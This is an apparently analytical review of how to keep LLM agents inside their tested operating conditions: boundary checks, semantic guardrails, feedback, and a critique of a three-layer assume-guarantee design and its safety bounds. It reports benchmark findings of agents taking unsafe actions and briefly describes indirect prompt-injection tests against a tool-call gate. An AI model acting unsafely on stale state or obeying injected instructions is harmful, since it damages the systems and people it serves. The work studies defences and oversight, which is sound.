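# Deterministic Checks of an LLM Agent's Operating Conditions, Compared with Semantic Guardrails and Feedback

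## Operating conditions, and three ways to keep an agent inside them

An LLM agent is a computer system in which a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, chooses actions and other software carries them out. The agent works in a loop. The model receives an instruction and any available information about its surroundings, then writes a plan or a single next step. It issues that step as a call to a tool, such as a database client, a payment service or a robot's motor controller. The result is added to the text the model reads, and the model chooses again. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points to two properties that make such systems hard to assure. Each action changes the world the agent observes next, so an early error can spread through the rest of the task. The model also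 picks its words partly at random, so the same instruction can produce different plans on different runs.

Developers test an agent under certain conditions, users then run it under conditions of their own, and nothing in the agent loop compares the two. Engineers can address this in three broad ways. A boundary check compares the current environment with the tested conditions, both before and while the agent acts. A semantic guardrail evaluates the meaning of a request, plan or output. Feedback-based correction gives the agent information about what went wrong so that it can revise its next step.

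### The operational design domain

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed it and under which they showed that it works. The term comes from driving automation, where the usual definition is in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which a driving system is designed: environment, geography, time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. SAE's definition covers only design, so showing that the vehicle works on that base requires separate evidence.

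J3016 does not specify how to write a domain down. BSI, the British standards body, published the first taxonomy for doing so, PAS 1883, in August 2020, according to Zenzic's *New BSI taxonomy to help fast-track safe automated driving* (2020). Its content fed into a 2023 international standard, ISO 34503, and BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying that standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, as the standard is titled, sets out a hierarchy of static and dynamic conditions and a format for stating them. It applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4, because a Level 5 system has no limits to state. The format matters because a human reader can understand a condition such as "fair weather", but a program cannot test for it until somebody has picked a sensor and a threshold.

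The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the idea to machine learning in the second issue of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, and the ODD refines them for the machine-learning component inside it. EASA separates the two because a description detailed enough for the aircraft system is too coarse for the people who must select training data and later monitor the data that arrives in service. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), a paper with an Airbus author, also focuses on data. It builds an ODD from the parameters and categories of data that the component can encounter, whereas road-vehicle engineers develop one from scenarios.

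An ODD is still hard to write. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA makes these definitions central but gives developers no further guidance on producing them, so it proposes a tabular language for writing them. A deeper problem is that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out. The boundary is hardest to define for the systems that most need one, and a general-purpose agent that takes orders in ordinary English is close to the extreme case.

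### Why evidence stops at the boundary

In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) described AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The qualification is there for a reason, and a little arithmetic shows it. The chance that a run ends safely is

Pr(safe) = Pr(safe | inside) × Pr(inside) + Pr(safe | outside) × Pr(outside).

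Suppose tests put the first factor at 99%, and one run in ten takes place outside the domain. The first term is then 0.891. The second could be anything from 0 to 0.1, so the overall figure is between 89.1% and 99.1%. More testing inside the domain makes the 99% estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the second term. The agent may do well outside the domain. Dario and colleagues likewise allow that machine learning performance may fall outside the ODD without causing a safety problem. But nobody has grounds for counting on the agent to do well there.

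*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and industry documents, concludes that testing cannot cover every scenario a learned system will meet, and that even subtle changes in the operating context can degrade the system. It treats monitoring in service as an extension of testing. Under guidance from the University of York, the developer of an autonomous vehicle has to support three claims: that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. A boundary check is meant to support the claim about detection. If it caught every exit from the defined conditions, the success rate of the safe-state procedure, which engineers can test, would replace the unknown term in the sum.

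Most LLM agents have no certificate. Even in aviation, the second issue of EASA's concept paper covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, and for now keeps both out of the most critical functions. The third issue, which EASA (2026) released as a proposal in June, adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI; large language models were among the emerging technologies on the agenda at an EASA event that September. Bensalem and colleagues observe that companies are deploying agents in safety-critical settings before a theory for certifying them exists. So when writers on agents speak of "certified conditions", they usually mean the conditions under which somebody tested the agent, and often nobody has written those down. The driving and aviation documents all concern the environment of vehicles and their perception systems, and none contains a trial of a boundary check on an LLM agent.

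### State estimate, verdict and fallback

A program can compare only an estimate of the world's current state with the ODD. The estimate comes from sensors, databases and logs, and may be wrong or out of date. Bensalem and colleagues make this comparison the middle part of a three-layer design. In their notation, W is the set of all possible world states, W_ODD is the subset inside the domain, and ŵ is the estimate. The check returns yes if ŵ lies in W_ODD and no otherwise. They want it to be deterministic, meaning that the same estimate always gives the same answer, so that auditors can reconstruct each decision. Uncertainty enters only in the step that produces ŵ.

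A deterministic check can still be wrong if its estimate is wrong. It lets the agent proceed when ŵ is inside the domain but the true state is outside (a miss), and it stops legitimate work in the reverse case (a false block). A domain with hard edges makes false blocks likely when conditions briefly cross a limit, and SAE International allows for this. In one of its examples, a Level 3 highway system whose ODD requires visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they have faded. The system steers by its map and the car ahead until the lines return, and prompts the human to take over only if they are missing for longer. Whoever writes the ODD therefore has to decide how large a deviation may be and how long it may last.

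The fallback is the planned response to a "no". In driving, after a failure or on leaving the ODD, either the human resumes driving, or the human or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. SAE defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it requests help, while a Level 4 system has to reach the minimal risk condition alone. SAE treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and a system that can drive may not be able to perform the fallback.

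That separation also applies to LLM agents, for which Bensalem and colleagues list a restricted plan and a human takeover as possible fallbacks. But stopping is less reliably safe for an agent than for a car, which is stable once parked on the shoulder. An agent that halts halfway through restructuring a database may leave tables that neither the old nor the new version of an application can read. The minimal risk condition in that case is more likely to be a completed rollback, with the agent's write access withdrawn and an engineer notified.

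### Specified, familiar and correct

A system can be outside its ODD even when its inputs look normal. Dario and colleagues distinguish the ODD from the training distribution and the model scope. The ODD contains the conditions that engineers specified. The training distribution contains the kind of input the model learned from, and an input can fall outside it because of a change in form (fog over a familiar scene) or in content (a new kind of object). The model scope contains the inputs that this particular model answers correctly. Nobody can list the model scope in advance, because that would require knowing the correct answer for every possible input.

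The sets overlap but are not identical. Models sometimes generalise to inputs unlike any they trained on, and they sometimes fail on ordinary ones. Adversarial inputs, which attackers alter in ways people do not notice, are a known cause of such failures. Training data can also fall outside the specified conditions. In the runway-detection experiment by Dario and colleagues, only about 64% of the 12,212 available training images met their limits on the aircraft's position and attitude.

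The mismatch is likely to be even larger for a language model. Its training text includes so much about production databases that a detector of out-of-distribution inputs would not flag a session on a production server, and the model may well write flawless commands for it. The session is still outside the ODD if the agent's owner tested and permitted the agent only on test servers. Bensalem and colleagues make the general point that such detectors identify departures from the training data but don't determine whether the system's guarantees apply in its current environment.

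### One migration, three mechanisms

Suppose a company lets an agent run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on its test database but never on the production database that serves customers. The agent's ODD is the set of conditions under which the developers tested it: a server from a fixed list, no open customer sessions, and a backup less than a day old. An engineer asks the agent to apply the latest migration to the test database and remove the tables that the migration makes obsolete. The agent's plan is sensible, but somebody edited a configuration file the day before, and the connection named "test" now leads to the production database.

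A semantic guardrail checks the request and the plan before anything runs. It can verify that this engineer may order migrations and that the plan matches the request, and it can look for forbidden commands. Here the request and plan pass these checks, so the guardrail lets the plan through. The company could configure it to refuse every table deletion, but that would also block the same legitimate job on the real test server.

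A boundary check ignores the wording and queries the server for its identity, the number of open sessions and the age of the last backup, then compares the answers with the list of tested conditions. The identity does not match, so the check blocks the migration, and the fallback limits the agent to read-only access until the engineer has investigated. This result depends on the source of the state estimate. If the check had read the label in the configuration file instead, it would have found the word "test" and approved the migration. The check also has to run again before each write, because a connection can switch to another server a second after the first check. It does not catch bad plans, such as deleting the wrong table on a genuine test server, because every condition still holds.

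Feedback comes after the agent has tried something. It works well when a command misspells a table's name, because the database returns an error without changing anything and the agent can easily correct the spelling. If a harmful command succeeds on production, correction is post-hoc, meaning that the action has already taken effect. The first sign of trouble may be a jump in failed customer orders. The agent can then restore the backup, but it cannot recover orders that arrived after the backup was made unless another record of them exists.

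### What, how and when

People often conflate three questions about these mechanisms. The first is what the mechanism examines, which can be the environment, the plan, or an output such as a single tool call or its result. The second is whether it decides by a fixed rule or with a trained model. The third is whether it decides before or after the action takes effect. A gate is any component that can allow, block or replace an action before it takes effect, whatever it examines and however it decides. The migration example includes several combinations of these properties.

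| Mechanism | What it examines | How it decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server identity compared with a list of test servers | Environment | Fixed rule | Before each write |
| Detector trained on normal server activity | Environment | Trained model | Before or during the run |
| Filter that refuses any plan with a table deletion | Plan | Fixed rule | Before the run |
| Language model judging whether the plan fits the request | Plan | Trained model | Before the run |
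| Row count returned to the agent | Output | Fixed rule or the agent's own model | After the write |

The third row causes the most confusion, because a rule engine can be deterministic and never check the environment. Bensalem and colleagues place three well-known agent guardrails in this category and say that all three address intent and policy. AgentSpec enforces constraints written in a small purpose-built language, Agent-C uses a logic solver to enforce rules about the order of actions, and ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents and reasons over them with probabilities. A good result for one of them is evidence about the agent's plans and tool calls, but not about whether the agent should have been operating in that environment.

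RoboGuard and Safety Chip, two safety systems for robots, use a model of the robot's surroundings to limit particular actions. Bensalem and colleagues distinguish this from deciding whether the robot has authority to operate in the present conditions. Inner Monologue also uses information about the environment, but only after execution begins, when it passes observations from the scene back to a robot's language model so that the model can replan.

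Timing can also vary within one mechanism. If the agent first runs its migration on a disposable copy of the database and reads the errors, it gets feedback before it changes anything of value. But no customers are connected to the copy, so a run without errors gives little evidence of what the same commands would do to a server in use.

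## The proposal for a fixed check on operating conditions, and the argument for it

Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers of checks around an LLM agent. A user layer compares the agent's plan with the user's intent, relevant policies and ethical rules before the system observes the environment. An operational layer then examines the current environment. This layer contains the boundary check and decides how much freedom the agent gets once the environment has passed. A functional layer supervises movement while the agent acts. Their May 2026 position paper contains a design, a formal argument that three layers are the minimum, and a numerical example, but no experiment.

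### Inside the operational layer

The layer has four inputs: the plan that the user layer approved, the user layer's limits on that plan, current sensor data, and a written ODD. A monitor turns the sensor data into the state estimate ŵ. It also computes the probability that the world is outside the ODD, which engineers can use to set safety margins. For example, a noisy light sensor would justify a stricter brightness threshold.

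A guardrail compares ŵ with the domain and returns a binary verdict. If the verdict is "valid", the plan proceeds unchanged. Otherwise, a fallback reduces the plan to the part inside the domain or hands control to a human. The layer reports its status as nominal, degraded or minimal risk condition. The check runs before and during execution.

They describe the domain along five dimensions:

- **Physical:** geometry, obstacles and how things move.
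- **Perceptual:** which sensors are working and how good visibility is.
- **Contextual:** time of day, occupancy and access restrictions.
- **Governance:** who may authorise what, and which policies apply where.
- **Social or normative:** restricted roles and privacy.

The physical, perceptual and contextual dimensions follow ISO 34503, the road-vehicle standard. Bensalem and colleagues added the other two because LLM agents work inside institutions. A crowded hospital corridor is outside a robot's domain at an hour when the hospital forbids crossing it, even though the robot may be physically able to cross. For the database agent in the earlier example, a maintenance window would be a contextual condition, and an approved change request would be a governance condition.

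The design treats the five dimensions as separately certifiable, although they may interact. For example, a robot might cope with dim light in an empty corridor and with a crowd in bright light, but not with a crowd in dim light. Separate limits on light and crowding would still allow the robot to operate in a dim, crowded corridor.

The layer also limits what the agent may do in a valid environment by setting an autonomy envelope, E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H). L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is the longest the agent may run before a checkpoint. When conditions get worse, the layer has to respond conservatively, for example by lowering L or removing tools from Π.

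*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes a similar scheme for agents that run computer networks. Each level of autonomy is a contract that specifies what the agent may observe, which tools it has, what evidence it must collect, which checks it must pass, how to undo its changes, and its budget. An agent is an autonomous operator rather than an adviser if its level includes any tool that changes the live system. This scheme too is a design template that has not been tested in a trial.

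Each layer also issues caps, which are numerical limits on quantities such as speed or force, and zones, which are forbidden places or situations. The design merges them by a fixed rule:

caps_final = min(caps_U, caps_O, caps_F)

zones_final = zones_U ∪ zones_O ∪ zones_F

Here U, O and F stand for the user, operational and functional layers. Because the lowest cap and every forbidden zone apply, no layer can relax another's restriction. But individually reasonable restrictions may together leave the robot no permitted route. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a maximally cautious layer could block every action, and do not resolve the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

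### The contract between layers

Assume-guarantee contracts connect the three layers. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, define a contract as a pair (A, G). A states what the component may assume about its surroundings, and G states what the component must then do. If M is the set of all runs the component can produce, it satisfies the contract when

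M ∩ A ⊆ G,

so every run that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. A run that breaks the assumption can't violate the contract, whatever happens in it. The contract therefore has the same limit as a test certificate.

Bensalem and colleagues chain the contracts so that each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. The user layer guarantees an authorised plan that breaks no policy. Given such a plan, the operational layer guarantees to keep execution inside the ODD, block any part of the plan that would leave it, and bring the agent to a minimal risk condition if the environment moves outside the ODD anyway. The functional layer relies on this and guarantees that the robot doesn't collide with anything or use excessive force.

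No check can guarantee that a robot will stay inside its operational design domain (ODD), because lights can fail and people can walk into corridors. The checking layer can guarantee only its response when conditions leave the ODD. Until the robot reaches a safe state, the functional layer is working on the false assumption that conditions are still inside it.

Contracts of this kind also exist for agents that act only through software. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that expresses requirements on a sequence of tool calls as contracts, which separate assumptions about the environment from the agent's guarantees. ContrAgent supervises tool calls but does not check whether the agent should be operating in its current environment.

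### A robot in a care home

The running example in Bensalem and colleagues' paper is a service robot in a two-floor home for elderly people. It has a mobile base, a jointed arm, a depth camera and a laser scanner. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check each resident's hydration and wellbeing, bring water if needed, and leave residents alone during rest periods. A language model turns the instruction into a plan.

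The user layer would reject a plan that omitted the water, entered a room during rest hours without the caregiver's override, or took the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. If the plan has none of these faults, the operational layer then finds that Room 15 is off limits because a clinical procedure is in progress. It blocks that visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but within the domain as long as the robot stays below a maximum speed, so the layer lets the robot through with a speed cap.

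The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the arm's force while the robot hands over the water. In Room 18, somebody has moved the furniture and blocked the delivery point, so the layer sends an updated obstacle map back to the operational layer. If the robot can't finish the task safely, the user layer can have the plan recomputed.

In this example, the verdict is more complicated than a yes or no on whether ŵ is in the domain. The dim corridor is acceptable only if the robot moves slowly. Adding speed to the domain would make that verdict binary again, with dim light and slow movement inside the domain and dim light and fast movement outside it. Room 15 is harder to fit into this form. The world as a whole is still in the domain, since the robot may visit the other two rooms, and only the visit to Room 15 is invalid. The layer can detect that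 only by reading the plan. This check therefore examines the plan and the environment together, which matters for the argument about how many layers an agent needs.

The robot's cameras probably can't see through the door of Room 15 either. The information would have to come from a schedule or from a nurse who marks the room as closed, and if the nurse forgets, the check will approve the visit.

### The case against existing methods

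A semantic guardrail that reads only the request, the policies and the plan cannot perform this check. If the same instruction and plan occur on two afternoons, with Room 15 open on one and closed on the other, the guardrail receives identical inputs and has no basis for treating the two visits differently. The argument is sound and applies equally to a hand-written rule and the best possible language model, given only those inputs.

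The argument covers only guardrails that receive no information about the world. Bensalem and colleagues put AgentSpec in that class, but *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes AgentSpec's rules as including conditions on the current execution context. Whether such a tool receives information about its environment depends on the data that developers connect to it.

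They reject out-of-distribution detectors as a substitute because unfamiliar input differs from an untested environment. But in discussing drift in deployment, they cite the same two papers on out-of-distribution detection as examples of ODD monitoring. The two passages are compatible if the detector supplies input to the monitor without replacing it. The detector could warn that camera images no longer resemble those engineers used to test the robot's vision. That warning is relevant to the perceptual dimension but not to who may enter Room 15.

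One argument for the fixed check is that Inner Monologue's feedback reaches the robot's planner too late. How much this matters depends on what the agent has done by then. A robot that opens the door of Room 15 has already interrupted the procedure, whereas an agent that fails to read a file has usually lost only a moment. A step-by-step agent also receives the observation from one step before it takes the next, so the feedback may well come early enough. But feedback alone cannot stop the next step if the model ignores the observation.

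Bensalem and colleagues also point to Agent-SafetyBench, a 2024 benchmark on which none of sixteen agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents did much worse on safe behaviour (30.4%) than on safe content (68.4%). Bensalem and colleagues rightly do not treat this as proof, because the scores show that agents act unsafely but not how many of those actions a boundary check would have stopped.

### Does the verdict have to be deterministic?

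Bensalem and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the check must be deterministic. In their appendix, they call determinism "an engineering choice rather than a logical requirement" and explain that random verdicts would complicate audits. Later in the same paragraph, they describe the deterministic verdict as "required for assume–guarantee composability", meaning that the contracts of separate layers could not be combined without it.

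Contract theory supports the weaker answer. Delahaye and Caillaud consider components that satisfy their contracts with some probability, rather than always. They prove that if one component satisfies its contract with probability at least β₁ and another with probability at least β₂, the pair satisfies the combined contract with probability at least β₁ × β₂. The theorem requires the two components to have separate random inputs that neither controls. An agent's layers may not meet that condition, since they process the same plan and may share a language model.

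Even then, by the chain rule of probability, the probability that both layers succeed is the probability that the first succeeds times the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did. This rule applies to random verdicts as well as fixed ones. Bensalem and colleagues cite *Probabilistic Contracts* (2011), a later paper by Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, to support the claim that determinism preserves composition. But that paper deals with stochastic systems and includes theorems for reasoning about them in combination.

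The functional layer needs a verdict that is fixed before the robot moves. A check that drew a random number once and recorded its answer would also provide this. Repeatable verdicts help auditors, but a trained classifier with frozen weights can provide them too. A written rule also lets an investigator read which condition failed.

### How errors in the estimate reach the verdict

A deterministic check passes on every error in its estimate. Suppose 5% of the states in which an agent finds itself are outside the ODD, the check misses 10% of those, and it blocks 2% of the states that are inside. Out of 1,000 states:

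| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 931 | 5 | 936 |
| Blocked | 19 | 45 | 64 |

About 0.5% of the approved states (5 of 936) are still outside. That is roughly a ninth of the share with no check, but the deterministic rule does not help remove the rest. About 30% of the blocks are false, even though the false-block rate is only 2%, because most states are inside.

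The general formula, with q for the share of states outside, m for the miss rate and f for the false-block rate, is

Pr(outside | approved) = qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − f)).

The result depends on where people use the agent. If 20% of states were outside the domain, the same check would leave about 2.5% of approved states outside it. An operator therefore can't take the residual risk from a supplier's test report without knowing q for their own site.

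Repeating the check helps only with some errors. If the misses are independent, a state that stays outside the domain gets past two checks 1% of the time. If a wrong database entry causes the misses, the state may get past every check. Repetition also makes false blocks more likely. If those errors are independent, a task that stays inside the domain through 20 checks has about a one-in-three chance of being falsely blocked at least once.

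An experiment on coding agents suggests how much a wrong estimate can matter. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied the records that such agents keep about a software project and reuse in later tasks, such as whether a code branch is protected against forced overwriting. On 150 tasks, they changed one stored record and left everything else the same. The share of tasks with an unsafe action rose from 0% to 42.7%, and the share with a correct and safe outcome fell from 80.7% to 38.7%.

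Telling the agent to check for itself helped only partly. On another set of 150 tasks with a wrong record, Peng and colleagues told the agent to inspect the workspace and refresh its information. It did so in 105 of them, and it still acted unsafely in 15.3% of the tasks. This supports using a check that runs every time, whether or not the model initiates it.

Their system, StateWise, first identifies which records influence a proposed action. It verifies them with read-only queries or a question to the developer, corrects the stored record and has the agent plan again. A final gate then compares the new action with the verified state. On the original 150 tasks with a corrupted record, 93.3% ended correctly and none involved an unsafe action. Removing the verification step lowered the share of correct outcomes by 78.7 percentage points, because the agent then completed none of the tasks that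 required it to act. Removing the final gate lowered it by 2.7 points.

Those losses mostly reflect unfinished tasks, so they don't measure how many accidents each part prevents. Peng and colleagues also used simulated developer answers and corrupted only one record at a time. Their evidence concerns the state from which an agent plans its tool calls and doesn't involve an ODD. Even so, a boundary check that reads the same stale record as the agent will make the same mistake, so much of the engineering effort should go into estimating the state accurately.

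### Information sets and the collapse argument

The claim that an agent needs at least three layers is based on when information becomes available. Bensalem and colleagues define three information sets. I_U contains the request, the policies and the user's role. I_O adds the sensor data, the estimate ŵ and the ODD, and I_F adds the robot's actual movements and the control commands.

Each set strictly contains the one before it, as long as the world is sometimes outside the ODD and the robot sometimes fails physically even inside it. The proof compares pairs of runs. Two runs with the same request and plan are identical in I_U, but the world may be inside the ODD in one and outside it in the other. Similarly, two runs with the same plan and world state are identical in I_O, but one may end in a collision because motors do not respond exactly the same way each time.

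They then state three requirements, or desiderata:

- **D1:** The system must authorise the plan before execution, using only information available before it observes the world. Physical actions are often irreversible, so correction afterwards is not enough.
- **D2:** Operational safety depends on the actual state of the world, so nobody can certify it before the sensors have reported.
- **D3:** Dynamical safety depends on the robot's path, which does not exist until the robot is moving.

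The collapse argument covers each way of merging two layers. If one check replaces the user and operational layers, it must either run before sensor data arrive, and so rely on an assumed state of the world or block almost everything, or run afterwards and break D1. If one check replaces the operational and functional layers, the ODD verdict becomes tied to data that change at every control step, and the controller loses the stable assumption on which its guarantee depends. If one component replaces the user and functional layers, it has to do one job before execution and the other during it, so it still contains a boundary between the two jobs.

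Bensalem and colleagues conclude that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages either violates a requirement or rebuilds the three stages inside a single component. In quantitative terms, they add that the overall safety probability of a true two-stage system cannot be split into factors that auditors can estimate separately.

A check can't use data it doesn't have, but this limits only a check made before the sensor data arrives. Since I_O contains everything in I_U, a later check can still determine whether the user authorised the plan.

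### One gate for the plan and the state

This suggests a simpler design in which the sensors run while the motors stay locked, and a single gate tests the plan and the state together and releases the motors only if both pass. Bensalem and colleagues reply that an unauthorised plan may already have started to act by the time a joint check finishes. That would happen only if the gate failed to keep the motors locked. D1 does rule out the joint gate, because it allows authorisation to use only information from before any observation. But they justify D1 on the grounds that actions are irreversible, which supports only requiring authorisation before action.

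An early check on the plan is necessary when the agent has to act in order to observe its conditions. A robot may have to drive down the corridor to find out how dark it is, and switching on a camera in a bedroom may already breach somebody's privacy. The case for a separate early check is weaker for a database agent, because reading the server's identity is usually harmless.

The division between plan and world is also unclear in the care-home example, because whether a visit would disturb a resting resident depends partly on whether the resident is resting. The operational layer already receives the plan together with the sensor data, decides before execution which parts are valid, and returns a modified plan. If it also tested authority, it would be the joint gate.

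*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind, which places one deterministic gate before each tool call. The gate classes a call as "forbidden" if it exceeds the authority that the user's request gives the agent. Otherwise, the gate looks up which facts must be true before such an action and checks which of them it has not yet verified. If any are unverified, the call is "waiting", and the agent may propose a further step to establish or observe them. If all are verified, the call is "ready" and goes ahead.

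Xiong and colleagues tested the gate on three benchmarks of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. No attack succeeded. Their evidence concerns tool calls and the facts needed for each one, so it doesn't show that the gate would recognise an environment where the agent had never been tested.

SecureGARD also illustrates Bensalem and colleagues' answer to this objection. It checks authority and then state, so on their account it reproduces two of the stages inside one component. They consider hidden stages worse than explicit ones because auditors cannot certify hidden ones separately.

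This reply makes the claim about the number of layers very hard to refute, because a single gate counts as evidence for three layers if it fails and as three hidden layers if it works. A single gate also doesn't have to hide its stages. SecureGARD gives different verdicts for missing authority and missing facts, and a developer could log both and measure the errors of each. The third layer is also difficult to identify in an agent that only edits databases, since it has no arm or wheel whose path needs controlling.

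The argument still leaves a testable claim, that separate layers are easier to certify and maintain. Engineers could build the same checks as a single component and as separate components, plant the same faults in both versions, and compare the misses, the false blocks and how long auditors take to find each fault. Bensalem and colleagues report no such comparison.

### The four bounds

They also calculate how safe the whole system is. "Safe" means that all three guarantees hold in the same run. Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold, and F_U, F_O and F_F the corresponding failures. Bensalem and colleagues offer four expressions:

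- **B1:** Pr(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2
- **B2:** Pr(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 + Pr(F_U ∩ F_O) + Pr(F_U ∩ F_F) + Pr(F_O ∩ F_F)
- **B3:** Pr(safe) = 1 − Pr(F_U ∪ F_O ∪ F_F)
- **B4:** Pr(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

B1 uses only the individual success rates. B2 adds the probability that each pair of layers fails in the same run, and B3 also adds the probability that all three do. In B4, p_O|U is the probability that the operational guarantee holds given that the user guarantee does, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional guarantee holds given the other two.

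For the care-home robot they use the illustrative values p_U = 0.95, p_O = 0.90 and p_F = 0.92. The value of p_U draws on published results for AgentSpec and ShieldAgent, which concern plans and actions. For p_O, they assume that a purpose-built check would do better than language models do at refusing out-of-domain questions, and the value does not come from measurements of any boundary check. They also assume that each pair of layers fails together in 2% of runs and all three in 0.4%, and for B4 they take p_O|U = 0.94 and p_F|OU = 0.96.

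| Expression | Value | Offered as | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.770 | Lower bound | Valid lower bound |
| B2 | 0.830 | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| B3 | 0.826 | Exact value | Exact for the stated overlaps |
| B4 | 0.857 | Exact value | Exact, but for different overlaps |

The arithmetic in each row is right, but B2 cannot be a lower bound because it is larger than the exact value in B3. The mistake is in how overlaps are counted. Adding the three failure rates gives 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23, which counts a run twice if two layers fail in it. Subtracting the pairwise overlaps, 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, corrects this, but a run in which all three layers fail is then added three times and subtracted three times, so the total of 0.17 omits it. The failure probability is therefore at least 0.17, and safety is at most 0.83.

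Adler, Karp and Ross (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union*, note the standard result that stopping the calculation after an even number of terms gives a lower bound on the probability that at least one event occurs. Here the events are failures, so a lower bound on the probability of failure gives an upper bound on the probability of safety.

The same pairwise information does give a valid lower bound on safety. Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, list an inequality due to Kwerel that subtracts only 2/n of the overlaps for n events. With three layers, the probability of failure is at most 0.23 − (2/3)(0.06) = 0.19, so safety is at least 0.81. Given these inputs, the true figure lies between 0.81 and 0.83, depending on how often all three layers fail together.

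B4's 0.857 is outside that range. B3 and B4 are both exact expressions for the same probability, so they would agree if their inputs were consistent. The stated failure rates and overlaps imply p_O|U = (1 − 0.05 − 0.10 + 0.02) / 0.95, or about 0.916, instead of the assumed 0.94. A value of 0.94 would require the user and operational layers to fail together in about 4.3% of runs, more than twice the rate used for B3. With the implied values, B4 also gives 0.826. The difference between 0.857 and 0.826 comes entirely from B4's more favourable inputs, so it is not evidence that B4 is the more precise method.

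Bensalem and colleagues do warn that B2 can mislead, but for a different reason. They say true risk increases as the layers fail together more often. But if each layer's own failure rate stays the same, the risk of at least one failure goes down, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. Those runs may do more harm, which the formulas don't measure.

Real values for the probabilities would be hard to obtain. An agent's steps depend on earlier steps, so ordinary statistical methods for independent samples do not apply. Developers would also have to estimate the probabilities again after replacing the language model. An error of four percentage points in p_O|U changes B4 by about 3.6 points.

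Under Bensalem and colleagues' own formula, strengthening one layer can compensate for a small loss in another, although they say it never does. If p_O falls from 0.90 to 0.87, B1 drops to 0.74, and raising p_F from 0.92 to 0.95 brings it back to 0.77. This compensation is limited, because the probability that at least one layer fails is never smaller than the failure rate of the worst layer, as a Fréchet bound in Patil and Tanaka's list implies. In Bensalem and colleagues' example, faulty sensors reduce p_O to 0.75, so the whole system can be safe in at most 75% of runs, even if the other two layers never fail.

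## What theory says fixed rules, learned judges and feedback can enforce

The three-layer argument rests on the assumption that each layer can provide some guarantee. Computer security researchers have long studied which guarantees one program can provide by monitoring another and intervening. Some of the limits they found come from the policy being enforced, so better engineering can't remove them.

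### Safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has no information about what happens after that step, so it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows after finitely many steps and can't be repaired by later steps.

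"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property. Schneider enforces it with a machine that has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves the machine to the "file read" state, which has no transition for sending. The monitor running this machine stops the program if it then tries to send a message.

"Every customer who pays eventually gets the service" is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove a violation. However long a customer has waited, the seller could still deliver. A deadline in seconds turns the rule into a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. If the deadline counts the program's own steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

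A monitor that halts everything immediately would satisfy any safety property that permits doing nothing. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) therefore requires more than soundness, which means that everything the monitor outputs obeys the policy and is broken by a missed violation. The monitor must also be transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy, so a false block breaks this requirement.

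### Holding actions back and planning ahead

Ligatti and colleagues showed that a monitor can go beyond safety properties if it can suppress and insert actions. Such a monitor, which they call an edit automaton, holds back a series of actions while the program carries on as if they had happened, then releases them once the series turns out to be compliant. This works for renewal properties, where an endless run is compliant exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are. For example, if a run must consist of complete database transactions, the monitor can hold back each transaction until it is finished.

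The method fails for actions that need a response from outside. For example, a monitor can't withhold an email until it sees the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. The method also fails for the rule "close every resource you open" when a program can hold two resources at once, because there may never be a moment when both are closed.

An LLM agent usually needs the result of one tool call before it can choose the next. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) analysed monitors under a similar constraint, where the monitor must let each compliant action through before it sees another. If the program can attempt its actions in any order, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert actions.

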